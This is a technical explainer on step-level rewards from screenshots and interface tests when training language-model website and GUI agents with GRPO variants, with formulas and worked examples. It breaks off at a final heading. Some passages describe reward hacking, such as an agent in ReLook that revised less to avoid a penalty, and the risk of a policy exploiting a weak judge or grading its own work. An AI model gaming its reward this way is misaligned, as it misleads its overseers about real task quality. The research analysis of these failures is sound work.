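# Step-by-step rewards from screenshots and interface tests in training language-model agents

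## Background: agents, group-relative training and rewards for single steps

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in a software environment over several rounds. In each round, it receives an observation, writes a command or a piece of code, and receives the result. Developers can train such an agent by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The model being trained is called the policy because it assigns a probability to every possible output. A step is one round, and a trajectory is the full sequence of steps in one attempt.

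The simplest reward is one score for the whole trajectory, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. When the agent's work appears on a screen, developers can instead score every step, using a screenshot or a test of the interface. Step scores give the training algorithm far more information, but each score may be wrong.

### Writing an interface and operating one

Suppose an agent has to build a booking website for a small hotel, with a calendar, a reservation form and a confirmation page. *WebGen-Agent* (Lu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for such tasks. In each step, a coding model creates or edits files, and the system then installs the site's dependencies and starts it. If the start-up fails, the agent gets the error messages and tries to fix the errors in the next step. If it succeeds, a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text,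 receives a screenshot of the landing page and returns a description, a score and suggestions. The coding model sees this written feedback, not the image. Once the page looks good enough, a graphical user interface (GUI) agent tests the site's functions by clicking, typing and scrolling. The hotel site might be a blank page after the first step, show a calendar after the third, and have a working form only after the sixth.

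The other setting is an agent that operates software somebody else wrote. For example, its task might be to make a word processor save automatically every five minutes. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test environment for such tasks, made of virtual machines that run real programs, including the LibreOffice suite. The agent sees a screenshot, the accessibility tree (a structured text listing of the windows, buttons and fields on the screen), or both. It responds with a mouse or keyboard command, such as a click at given coordinates, and then sees the new screen. On web pages, the document object model, the browser's own tree of page elements, can replace the accessibility tree. When the agent declares the task finished or runs out of steps (15 in the original experiments), a script written for that task inspects the machine and assigns the reward.

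A step score measures different things depending on the task. A judge (a model that assigns scores) can grade a half-built website as it stands. But the screen that follows a click is seldom good or bad in itself, so the judge has to rate whether the action, such as opening a menu, brought the agent closer to the goal.

### One score for many steps

An outcome reward is one score for a whole trajectory, while a process reward is a score for an individual step. A reward signal made of step scores is called dense. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) formally defines the difference by what the learner receives. Under process supervision it receives a reward for each step as it collects the trajectory, and under outcome supervision it receives only the total of these rewards for the complete trajectory. With real agents, however, the outcome reward usually comes from a separate check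 of the end state, and the step scores need not add up to it.

A learner that receives only an outcome reward has to work out which steps caused the result, which is called the credit-assignment problem. The problem gets harder as attempts get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on the problem, gives a length of 10 to more than 100 turns for agent trajectories and cites one software-engineering set-up that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives 50 to 200 steps for GUI tasks, with a reward of 0 at every step before the last. A success-or-failure reward carries at most one bit of information about the whole attempt. Zhang observes that if one wrong tool call at turn 3 makes the attempt fail, the dozens of correct actions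 after it receive the same penalty.

### Group-relative policy optimisation

Success on a hard task is more informative than success on an easy one, so a reward should be judged relative to the task's difficulty. The older standard method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), does this by training a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on language models for mathematics, dropped that network and introduced group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several attempts at the same task and compares their rewards.

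For a task $q$, the policy in its current state, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, produces a group of $G$ trajectories $o_1, \dots, o_G$ with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$. Each trajectory's advantage, the number that says how strongly training should make its outputs more or less likely, is its standardised reward:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Training then adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ so as to increase

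$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{u_{i,1} + \dots + u_{i,T_i}}{T_i}\right]$$

$$u_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}$$

Here $t$ counts tokens, not the agent's steps, $T_i$ is the number of tokens in trajectory $i$, and $u_{i,t}$ is the contribution of a single token. For an agent, the sum should cover only the tokens the model wrote; error messages and page descriptions serve as context. The ratio $\rho$ is the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability when it was sampled, so it starts at 1. Raising the ratio increases the objective when the advantage is positive, and lowering it does so when the advantage is negative. Clipping removes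 this incentive once the ratio has moved beyond a narrow band. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, for example, a token from a trajectory with a positive advantage adds nothing more to the objective once it is 20% more likely than when it was sampled, which limits how far one lucky sample can move the policy. The last term penalises distance from a fixed reference model, with weight $\beta$.

### A group of four

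For example, a group of four trajectories for the autosave task might receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1.

| Trajectory | What the agent does | Reward | Advantage of every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the options dialog, finds the right page, enters 5, clicks OK | 1 | +1 |
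| 2 | Does the same, but clicks Cancel at the end | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | Searches the wrong menus until its steps run out | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Opens a wrong menu, closes it, then proceeds as in trajectory 1 | 1 | +1 |

The last column follows from the objective, which contains a single $\hat{A}_i$ per trajectory. *TAPO* (2026) states explicitly that an agent's action at any step has the same advantage as the whole trajectory. So training discourages the three correct steps in trajectory 2 as strongly as the click on Cancel that made it fail, and it encourages the unnecessary detour in trajectory 4.

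The outcome reward is a noisy signal for single steps, but not a systematically wrong one. Trajectories 1 and 2 share their first three steps, one with +1 and the other with −1, so those pushes roughly cancel and the difference between OK and Cancel remains. The detour has no counterpart in this group, but over many groups a harmless detour will appear in failures about as often as in comparable successes, so its pushes will cancel too. Reducing the noise requires more attempts, and agent attempts take a lot of compute. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers to each mathematics question, whereas Lu and colleagues sampled five trajectories for each website.

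Some of the missing detail can be recovered without a judge. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent in a simulated web shop that clicks the wrong item, goes back, picks the right one and succeeds. Plain GRPO rewards both clicks equally. The paper's method finds pages that occur more than once within a group and compares the actions the agent took from each page. It discounts later rewards, so a click that leads directly to success scores higher than one that leads to a detour. The method depends on states recurring, as search-result pages do, but two half-written codebases will hardly ever be identical.

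A group gives no training signal when all its rewards are equal. If all four attempts fail or all four succeed, each reward equals the mean, every numerator is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the four trajectories (the standard deviation is also zero, so implementations set the advantage to zero). *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the chance of such a group as $p^G + (1-p)^G$ for a policy that succeeds with probability $p$. If the policy solves a task one time in ten, 66% of groups of four and 43% of groups of eight give no signal. Across 215,608 mathematics problems with known solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the figure at 44% for groups of eight. Step scores could provide a signal in some of these groups. For example, four failed booking sites all have outcome 0, but one may have a working calendar while another is a blank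 page.

Dividing by the standard deviation can turn small differences in reward into large advantages, which matters when a judge supplies the rewards. With one success in four attempts, the standard deviation is 0.43, and the advantages are +1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. Scores of 4, 4, 4 and 5 produce exactly the same advantages as 0, 0, 0 and 1, even if the judge gave the extra point by mistake. Feng and colleagues warn that groups with little variation, typically from very easy or very hard tasks, can get disproportionately large updates, and they also test a version without the division.

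### Where process rewards came from

Process rewards for language models were first developed in mathematics, where written solutions divide naturally into steps. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared supervision of individual steps with supervision of final answers and found similar final performance on grade-school problems. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison on harder, competition-style problems, with a stronger model and many more labels. Human labellers marked about 800,000 steps across 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. A reward model trained on these labels then picked the best of many candidate solutions to each test problem. Its picks were correct on 78.2% of the problems, clearly more than those of a reward model trained on final answers. Lightman and colleagues did not use the scores to train the model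 that wrote the solutions, so their result shows that step labels make a better grader, but not how well a policy learns from that grader.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, took that further step without the human labellers. They judged each step of a solution by its potential to lead to the correct answer, which they estimated by having a model finish the solution eight times from that point. They trained a reward model on labels that counted a step as good if at least one of the eight attempts reached the right answer, then used it in PPO to give a reward after each step. This raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on grade-school problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on the harder set. The same training with outcome scores reached 81.8% and 31.3%, so a little over a third of each gain came from scoring the steps. A few months later, *DeepSeekMath*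 applied the idea to GRPO, in a variant that gives each token the sum of the standardised rewards of the steps still to come.

### How interfaces differ from mathematics

A partial proof cannot be run, but a judge can evaluate an unfinished solution by reading it or by sampling continuations, as Wang and colleagues did. Sampling is easy in this case because only the text so far has to be restored. It is harder with agents. Zhang points out that feeding the history back into the model does not return the external environment to its earlier state. A virtual machine can return to a saved snapshot, but a live website that has already accepted an order cannot.

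Anyone can look at an interface and try it at any step. A browser can render the unfinished hotel site after every edit, and a GUI agent can press the booking button. For agents that operate software, Hu and colleagues list a changed web address, an altered page structure and a confirmed database transaction as evidence that a program can check. They add that rewards built on such evidence are easier to audit than free-form preference labels, but may still be incomplete or open to gaming.

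Screenshots are incomplete because much of the state never reaches the screen. Hu and colleagues model GUI tasks as partially observable, because the true state includes application memory, files, databases and the network, while the agent sees only an image or a listing of the visible elements. In the autosave example, the dialog closes and the same document reappears whether the agent clicked OK or Cancel, so the final screenshots of trajectories 1 and 2 may be identical. The hotel site can display "Booking confirmed" without storing a booking. The task scripts in *OSWorld* therefore read configuration files, saved documents and browser cookies, and in some cases need reverse engineering to decrypt a mail program's account data. The benchmark's 369 tasks needed 134 evaluation functions, all of which check how a task ended.

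Researchers working on credit assignment have so far focused more on the lack of reliable step-by-step checks than on hidden state. Of 42 methods that Zhang examined in full text, 32 explicitly address the lack of checks and 10 address hidden state. The 42 are not a random sample, and they include methods for pure reasoning, where hidden state matters less. Both problems affect a judge that scores steps from screenshots.

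## Scoring a website under construction from screenshots and interface tests

WebGen-Agent, which Lu and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, evaluates a half-built website by looking at screenshots and by testing the interface. These checks mainly give the coding model feedback, so they are useful even without training. The step scores are a by-product of this feedback, and they depend partly on the order in which the system collects it.

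### The loop in order

The coding model starts with the user's request and an empty codebase. After each edit, the system tries to install and start the site. If this fails, the step ends without a screenshot.

If the site starts, the VLM examines the screenshot of the landing page using two prompts. With the first, it gives written feedback. If it sees an error, such as "404 Not Found" or a stack trace, it copies out any message. Otherwise it describes the page's layout, components, colours and text, and suggests improvements, such as separating overlapping elements. With the second prompt, it grades the page's appearance from 0 to 5.

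After reading the description, the coding model either takes another step to work on the page's appearance or declares the screenshot satisfactory, which triggers an interface test. For the test, the coding model turns the user's request into an instruction for a GUI agent. Lu and colleagues give it an example instruction for a travel website, which tells the agent to check the cream background and dark-teal buttons, browse the tour routes, book hotels and packages, and try the search and filters. After the agent works through the site, a model reads the record of its actions, grades the result from 1 to 5 and suggests repairs. The loop ends when the site passes the test or after 20 steps.

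A test can only find faults in the functions it covers. Lu and colleagues manually inspected test instructions from four coding models and found that 77.2% of the instructions included a check for every requirement. Another 21.0% covered roughly 75 to 90% of the requirements. But the GUI agent may not reach a booking form even when it is instructed to try it.

### The two grading scales

| Grade | Appearance of the landing page | Result of the interface test |
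|---|---|---|
| 0 | Blank, or only a background colour or an error message | Not on the scale |
| 1 | Major rendering faults, chaotic layout | The vast majority of tested functions fail |
| 2 | Partial rendering, poor organisation | Many fail, a few work |
| 3 | Minor flaws, functional but unremarkable | About half work |
| 4 | No major errors, harmonious and modern | Most work, minor issues remain |
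| 5 | Flawless, innovative and memorable | Every tested function works exactly as expected |

The appearance scale measures both correctness and taste. A plain booking form with no rendering faults could still get a 3, because that grade's description includes a clean design that "lacks modern flair". The criteria also include how well the design fits the user's requirements, but the grading prompt, as printed in the paper, has no slot for the user's request, so the VLM would have to infer those requirements from the page. The grade is also based only on the landing page, so a broken layout on the hotel site's confirmation page would not lower it.

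The interface-test scale is closer to a measurement, since it depends on how many of the tested functions work. It doesn't cover functions the GUI agent didn't try.

### Backtracking and the choice of the best step

A later version of a website can be worse than an earlier one, because a repair to the calendar can break the reservation form. WebGen-Agent therefore keeps earlier versions along with their scores. After five consecutive steps with execution errors, it restores the codebase and the conversation to the best earlier step. It ranks steps by interface-test score, breaks ties by appearance, and takes the latest step if there is still a tie. When the loop ends, it uses the same ranking to choose the version the user receives.

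In one of the paper's example trajectories, the agent's first five attempts at a dashboard of regulatory policies failed. It had no working version to return to, so it started again from a new plan. The first new attempt had mismatched HTML tags, the second rendered correctly, and the third passed the interface test with a score of 5.

### Where the workflow decides the score

For training, Lu and colleagues add the two scores of each step. The three example trajectories in the paper contain these pairs, among others:

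| Website and step | Appearance | Interface test | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food distribution, first version | 3 | 0 (no test) | 3 |
| Food distribution, icons and cards added | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Food distribution, error handling added | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Financial dashboard, first version | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Financial dashboard, comparison tools added | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Policy dashboard, first version that rendered | 4 | 0 (no test) | 4 |
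| Policy dashboard, improved version | 5 | 5 | 10 |

In these examples, a step without an interface test gets a test score of 0, lower than the lowest grade a test can give. The first financial dashboard and the first policy dashboard that rendered both got a 4 for appearance, but their total scores are 6 and 4. The two-point gap doesn't show that the policy dashboard worked worse, because no GUI agent had tried it. In the second step of the food-distribution site, the GUI agent ran into blank pages, but the step still got one point more for function than the untested step before it.

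Skipping the test is harmless when the system picks the best version, since a tested site is preferable to an untested one, but it is harder to justify when the score is used as a reward. Declaring the screenshot satisfactory earns between one and five points, whatever the code does. The agent is also more likely to skip the test when the page looks unfinished, so a plain page can lose points both for its looks and for the missing test. Testing every page that renders would solve this but would require a GUI-agent session at each such step.

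The prompt for grading the interface test also seems to contain a mistake. As printed, it instructs the model to mark the test as passed and leave the suggestions empty if the test "reveals any flaw in the website implementation", and otherwise to mark it as failed and suggest improvements. The example outputs follow the opposite, sensible rule. The food-distribution site with blank pages got suggestions, and the financial dashboard without problems passed. The grade is a separate field, so a model that took the wording literally could still grade correctly, but it would stop work on faulty sites and send sound ones back for repair.

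The paper is also inconsistent about which model does this grading. In the description of the method it is the coding model, but in the experiments and the human check of the scores it is the VLM. This matters for training because, if the coding model did the grading, the policy would be grading its own work.

### What the feedback adds without training

Lu and colleagues tested the system on WebGen-Bench, a benchmark several of them helped build. It contains 101 website requests and 647 test cases. A GUI agent runs each test case and returns yes, partial or no. The reported accuracy figures are consistent with giving one point for each yes and half a point for each partial. A separate judge, GPT-4o, grades appearance.

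With DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, as the coding model, they added one kind of feedback at a time:

| Feedback and mechanisms | Accuracy (%) | Appearance | Sites that failed to start (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution messages only | 45.9 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| + screenshots | 46.6 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| + interface tests | 49.9 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| + backtracking | 51.2 | 3.7 | 0.2 |
| + choice of the best step | 52.6 | 3.8 | 0.2 |

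Screenshots mainly improved how the sites looked. Interface tests mainly improved how the sites worked, but lowered the appearance score from 3.6 to 3.4. Lu and colleagues suspect that code changes meant to improve functionality sometimes damaged the design or caused errors. Backtracking and choosing the best step more than made up for the drop.

With 647 test cases, each accuracy figure has a sampling error of about two percentage points, and more if tests of the same site tend to fail together. The 0.7-point gain from screenshots could therefore easily be chance, and even the 3.3-point gain from interface tests is uncertain. The total gain of 6.7 points is better supported. A separate experiment also indicates the size of the noise. When Lu and colleagues varied the step limit between 10 and 20, accuracy moved between 51.2% and 53.3% with no clear trend. Most of the benefit of iterating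 came at lower limits, with accuracy rising from 42.4% at two steps to 50.2% at six.

Visual feedback also explains only a small part of WebGen-Agent's lead over older systems. Bolt.diy, an open-source website builder, scored 20.8% with the same coding model. WebGen-Agent scored 25 points higher with execution messages alone, and adding all the visual components raised its score by fewer than seven more points. The full system was still weak on functionality, scoring 40.9% on those test cases compared with 72.5% on test cases about design.

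The VLM that gave the feedback, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, also ran the benchmark's functional tests, so the accuracy figures might favour sites built on its advice. Replacing it with GPT-4o as the source of feedback gives a rough check. Accuracy fell by only 0.5 points, and the appearance score, which GPT-4o assigns, fell from 3.8 to 3.6. Neither result suggests that a model strongly favours sites built on its own feedback, although both models could miss the same faults. Qwen2.5-VL-32B reached an accuracy of only 5.6% when it wrote the code itself, so a model evidently doesn't need to be good at building websites to give useful feedback on them.

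### Steps, rounds and whole outputs

Other researchers have trained models on screenshots and interface tests without giving each step its own reward. *ReLook* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has a judge score every round of revision, but averages the scores into one reward per trajectory. GRPO-AR, from *Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), and the method in *WebVibe* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) score only the finished page.

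| System | Evidence for the score | What gets a score | Reward in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGen-Agent | Screenshot of the landing page, interface test | Each step | One per step |
| ReLook | Three timed screenshots, the request and the code | Each round of revision | One per trajectory |
| GRPO-AR | Syntax check, full-page screenshot, interface test | The finished page | One per output |
| WebVibe | Scripted browser checks, comparison with reference screenshots | The finished site | One per output |

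### ReLook: scores for rounds, one reward for the trajectory

In ReLook, the policy writes a web page, a graphic or a small game and can then ask a VLM judge for feedback and revise its code. The system takes one screenshot when the page has loaded and two more at one-second intervals so that the judge can see animations. The system doesn't click anything, so the judge can only infer from the code and the images whether a button would work.

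If the judge scores three rounds at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, the trajectory's reward is the mean, 0.5, and every token the policy wrote in any round gets the same advantage. The last revision scored much higher than the earlier rounds, but averaging discards this information before training begins. A trajectory that stops after a single round scored 0.5 gets the same reward.

Li and colleagues set the reward to zero if any required screenshot is invalid because the page crashed or timed out. Only about 40% of outputs rendered at the start of training, compared with about 80% at the end, so most early attempts received no reward. They tried to soften this effect by telling the model in every prompt to write code that a browser can run.

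The second safeguard deals with revisions that make a page worse. Li and colleagues first tried a penalty for them, but the agent responded by revising less often, an example of reward hacking (raising the measured reward without doing the task better). They replaced the penalty with a rule that adds a revision to the trajectory only if its score beats the best score so far. If it doesn't, the policy tries again, up to ten times. Each accepted revision therefore raises the average, and revising no longer carries a risk.

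The rule depends heavily on the judge's accuracy, however, because the system requires no minimum margin and doesn't score an accepted revision a second time. Suppose that ten revisions are exactly as good as the original page and that the judge's errors are random and independent. All eleven pages are then equally likely to get the highest score, so about 91% of the time the system would accept a revision that is no better than the original.

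The method still improved results in the experiments. On 300 tasks from a visual coding benchmark, scored out of 100 by a different model from the training judge, a model with seven billion parameters scored 21.6 before training. Training on the visual score alone raised this to 24.9, adding the zero for invalid pages raised it to 25.8, and adding the acceptance rule raised it to 27.9. In a blind comparison on 100 tasks, human annotators preferred the trained model's output in 50 cases and the original model's in 20, and saw no difference in 30.

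Training with the visual score alone did not always improve function. On a separate set of front-end tasks with unit tests, it lowered the 7B model's pass rate from 65.0% to 63.3%, while an 8B model from another family improved from 57.5% to 61.8%. With the full method, both models passed more tests than before training.

### GRPO-AR: three scores for a finished page

Xiao and colleagues also use a GUI agent, but they train a model that writes the whole page in one go. An output first goes through a syntax check, which returns 1 or −1. If it passes, GPT-5 grades a full-page screenshot out of 100, with 40 points for following the user's instruction, 30 for aesthetics and readability, and 30 for structure. At the same time, a GUI agent based on GPT-4o lists the elements that matter most for the request, tries a fixed number of them and gives one point for each that responds correctly. The reward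 is a weighted sum of the three results:

$$r = w_{\text{exec}}\, r_{\text{exec}} + w_{\text{static}}\, r_{\text{static}} + w_{\text{interact}}\, r_{\text{interact}}$$

The weights matter a lot because the raw scores have very different ranges. In the paper's illustration, a pizza restaurant's page gets 93 points for its screenshot and 2 for three attempted interactions. With equal weights, one more working button would add only as much reward as one more point out of 100 for appearance. GRPO's standardisation doesn't correct this, since it rescales only the total reward.

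Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their GUI agent sometimes fails on a page that works, for example because irrelevant text misleads it. Each such failure counts as 0 and lowers the score. They argue that these failures are partly informative, because an interface that confuses the agent may also be unusual or poorly designed. That is plausible for a mislabelled button. But a policy trained on the score will learn to build pages that this particular agent can operate, and human visitors may have different difficulties.

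### WebVibe: scripted checks instead of a GUI agent

Jiang and colleagues avoid GUI agents in training because they consider them slow and unstable. Their model receives a text description, screenshots of every page and sheets of images and icons, and writes a complete multi-page website in a single output $Y$. The reward is

$$R(Y) = g(Y)\,\big(0.5\,F(Y) + 0.5\,V(Y)\big)$$

The render gate $g$ is 1 if the code is complete, starts without runtime errors and shows visible content, and 0 otherwise. $F$ is the share of scripted browser checks that the site passes. $V$ is the site's average visual similarity to reference screenshots, as judged by a VLM, across the pages and the states that follow an action. A site that passes 80% of the checks and has a similarity of 0.7 gets a reward of 0.75. If the code is cut off before the end of the file, the reward is 0 because $g$ is 0.

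Each check requires an interaction to produce the right visible change. For a search box, the script types a query, and the matching items must appear while the others disappear. A button that only changes its own colour fails. A state that the script can't reach also gets a visual score of 0, so one dead link can lower both the visual and interface-test halves of the reward.

Scripts have weaknesses too. In one example from the paper, a search should reduce a list from eight rows to three, but the script can't find the search field by its label, so all eight rows remain. The check would fail in the same way if the site had a working search field with a different label. This is fair when the label is part of the specification, as when the model has to reproduce a given design. But an open request such as "build a website for a small hotel" has no reference site to supply the labels or screenshots.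 Jiang and colleagues had to generate 31,542 websites together with their checks, whereas the judges in WebGen-Agent can work from the user's request alone.

Training with this reward helped most on unfamiliar tasks. On a public benchmark of 66 multi-page projects, a 9B model averaged 27.8 for function and appearance after supervised fine-tuning (training on example websites) and 39.8 after GRPO. On Jiang and colleagues' own benchmark, which resembles the training data and uses the same formula as the reward, the score rose only from 69.7 to 71.6. They explain that the fine-tuned model often repeated itself on the public tasks until it ran out of tokens. The render gate gives such outputs no reward, so part of the large gain probably came from learning to finish the file.

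A single score per website still doesn't show which click failed, and it applies to tens of thousands of tokens. Jiang and colleagues recover some of this detail without scoring individual steps. They take the worst of the failed outputs and show the same model a log of the browser checks, along with images of the reference site and the model's own site, each before and after the first failed action. The model then recalculates the probability of each token in its output, and training moves the predictions it makes without the log and images towards these new probabilities. After the same number of training steps, the functional score on the public benchmark was 50.5 with this method, 46.7 with the log but no images, and 43.4 with GRPO alone.

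## Training a website-building agent on its step scores

Lu and colleagues use WebGen-Agent's screenshot and interface-test scores to train the coding model itself, with a variant of GRPO that they call Step-GRPO. Plain GRPO gives every edit in an attempt the same advantage, while Step-GRPO gives each edit its own, so training can encourage one edit and discourage another in the same attempt.

### From two scores to an advantage

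The reward for step $j$ of trajectory $i$ is the sum of its two scores:

$$r_j^{(i)} = s_{\text{screenshot},j}^{(i)} + s_{\text{interface},j}^{(i)}$$

It ranges from 0, for a site that fails to start, to 10. Let $m$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and the standard deviation of all step rewards from all trajectories for one request. The advantage of a step is the distance between its reward and this mean, measured in standard deviations:

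$$\hat{A}_j^{(i)} = \frac{r_j^{(i)} - m}{\sigma}$$

Every token in that step's edit gets this advantage. Taken literally, the paper's formula applies only to code edits, so it leaves out the model's short message marking a screenshot as satisfactory. But the edit before that message still gets the interface-test points that the message makes possible.

The rest of the objective is GRPO's clipped objective without the KL penalty, which Lu and colleagues removed so that the model could adapt more freely to the rewards. Clipping still limits each update, but nothing in the objective keeps the policy close to the model it started from. The paper's training runs were short, but in a longer run the policy could drift far towards exploiting any weakness in the judge.

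### A worked example

In the paper's example trajectories from the previous section, the food-distribution site has step scores of 3, 6 and 8, and the financial dashboard has scores of 6 and 9. The food site went through further steps, but for the arithmetic we can treat the two as complete attempts, A and B, at the same request. The five scores have a mean of 6.4 and a standard deviation of 2.06.

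| Step | Score | Immediate (Step-GRPO) | Outcome (best step) | Cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 3 | −1.65 | −1 | −1.07 |
| A2 | 6 | −0.19 | −1 | +0.58 |
| A3 | 8 | +0.78 | −1 | +0.78 |
| B1 | 6 | −0.19 | +1 | +1.07 |
| B2 | 9 | +1.26 | +1 | +1.26 |

The last two columns show the alternatives Lu and colleagues tested. All three methods use the same step scores, so they differ only in how they distribute credit.

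The outcome version rewards each whole trajectory with its highest step score. That score is 8 for A and 9 for B, so every edit in A gets −1 and every edit in B gets +1. In a group of two, a one-point gap has the same effect as an eight-point gap. The edit that raised A from 3 to 6 gets the same penalty as A's weak first draft.

Using the best step's score as the outcome reward makes sense because WebGen-Agent delivers its best version to the user, whichever step produced it. But the reward can come from a different version than the one delivered, because WebGen-Agent ranks versions by interface test first. It would deliver a site that scored 3 for appearance and 5 for function over one that scored 5 and 4, while the outcome reward would use the second site's total of 9.

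The cumulative version follows the process-reward variant in *DeepSeekMath*, which adds the standardised scores of all later steps to each step's own. B's first draft gets −0.19 + 1.26 = +1.07, so training makes it more likely. Under Step-GRPO the same draft gets only its own score of −0.19, so training makes it less likely.

### Should a draft get credit for what follows?

Lu and colleagues defend the immediate version on the grounds that the scores directly reflect the website's quality at the current step. This argument has some merit because WebGen-Agent may deliver any version of the website it has tested. Each tested version is therefore a possible final product, and its score measures how good that product would be.

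But the immediate version ignores how an edit affects later ones. Suppose one first draft of the hotel site has a plain page and a well-organised booking database, while another has an attractive page with fixed text where the calendar should be. The second gets the higher screenshot score. If its code makes the calendar hard to add, the later edits get the low scores, and the draft that caused the problem keeps its advantage.

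The opposite error also occurs when a later version gets credit for earlier work. *TRIP-Bench* (2026), which trains agents for long dialogues, notes that a slightly worse turn can still get a higher reward because of the structure it inherits from earlier turns. It therefore rewards the change from one turn to the next, which has its own risks.

Adding up later scores addresses the first problem, but it doesn't suit scores that rate the whole product. If the agent adds a working calendar in step 3, the calendar raises the scores of steps 3, 4 and 5, and the sum counts it three times. The sum also depends on how many steps follow. Suppose one attempt scores 6, 8, 8, 8 and another scores 6, 9. The second edit in each attempt gets the same cumulative advantage, +1.34, even though the edit that scored 9 produced a better site and finished the job. The edit that scored 8 gets equal credit because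 two more edits followed it, neither of which raised the score.

The order of summing and standardising also matters. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) adds up later rewards, discounting more distant ones, then standardises the sums over all turns in the group. With the website scores and no discount, this would give A's first draft +1.26, the highest advantage of the five, and B's excellent final version −1.03. All the scores are positive, so a step with more steps after it has a larger sum. A strong discount would reduce the effect. *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026) avoids this problem by standardising the rewards before discounting and adding them up.

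None of the three versions in the table measures what an edit contributed. The immediate version probably does the least damage when later edits can repair most early mistakes, which may often be true of small websites. It would be a worse choice when an early design decision constrains everything that follows.

### Why first drafts get marked down

A first draft usually scores low because the agent has had no feedback yet, but Step-GRPO compares its score with an average that includes versions already repaired several times. If all five attempts at a request scored 3, 6 and 8 on their three steps, outcome GRPO would give no signal because the attempts would be tied. Step-GRPO would give the steps advantages of −1.30, +0.16 and +1.14 in every attempt, which reflect only the difference between early and late versions.

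According to *Back to the Definition* (2026), comparing a step's score with the average for the same step number across attempts introduces a systematic bias. By definition, an advantage compares an action with what the policy would achieve on average from the same state. All first drafts start from the same request, but after that each attempt has its own codebase, so the scores of other attempts are a poor estimate of that average. The criticism applies more strongly to Step-GRPO, which also averages over steps with different numbers.

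This bias has a fairly mild effect on training, because the probabilities of all possible first drafts add up to one and training can only move probability from some drafts to others. A penalty that is equal for all drafts therefore cancels out over many samples, and the draft that scored 6 is still reinforced more than the one that scored 3. With only five samples for each request, the penalty doesn't fully cancel and leaves some noise. The first edit probably contains the most code, since it has to create the site, so this noise would affect a large share of the tokens.

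The size of the penalty depends heavily on the other attempts in the group. Suppose that a third attempt, C, fails to start four times and then produces a site that scores 8. The mean falls from 6.4 to 4.0. Although the earlier websites are unchanged, the advantage of A's first draft goes from −1.65 to −0.28, and the advantage of the two versions that scored 6 goes from −0.19 to +0.55.

C supplies half of the ten scores because it took the most steps. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) works out this effect for trajectories that simply succeed or fail. If $q$ is the share of trajectories that succeed, and failures have $\Delta$ times as many turns as successes on average, the mean reward over all turns, $\mu$, satisfies

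$$\frac{1-\mu}{\mu} = \Delta\,\frac{1-q}{q}$$

When half the attempts succeed and failures take twice as many turns, $\mu$ is one third instead of one half. The longer failures therefore raise the credit for each successful turn from +1 to +1.41 and reduce the penalty for each failed turn from −1 to −0.71.

Step-GRPO's objective softens it further by dividing each trajectory's contribution by its length. A 2,000-token edit has half the weight in a 4,000-token trajectory but a tenth in a 20,000-token one. *AsyncWebRL*, which trains agents to operate websites, identifies this division as the root cause of trajectories that use more steps and tokens than necessary.

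One alternative is to compare only steps with the same number, as *CM2* (2026) does for turns in tool-use dialogues. In the worked example, A would get −1 and B +1 for each of the first two steps, but there would be nothing to compare A's third step with. Because of this problem, *TRIP-Bench* standardises a turn only if at least half of the group reached it. For websites, the step number is also a poor guide to the stage of the work, because one attempt may have a finished site at its third step while another may have a site that has failed to start three times.

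*Self-Induced Outcome Potential* gives a reason to prefer the pooled average. Standardising each turn number separately gives them all the same spread, so a trivial difference at one turn can count as much as a large difference at another, whereas pooling preserves the relative sizes of the differences.

Papers on training search agents differ on whether to pool all steps. *EG-GRPO* (2026) calls pooling all steps for a query naive and does it only when it can't find a closer match, such as another step taken from the same state. *LOTAPO* (2026) pools all search turns, but it scores each turn by how much it changed the likelihood of the answer, so an early turn doesn't lose points merely because the work is unfinished. Pooling is easier to justify for such scores than for WebGen-Agent's ratings of the whole site.

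### How the models were trained

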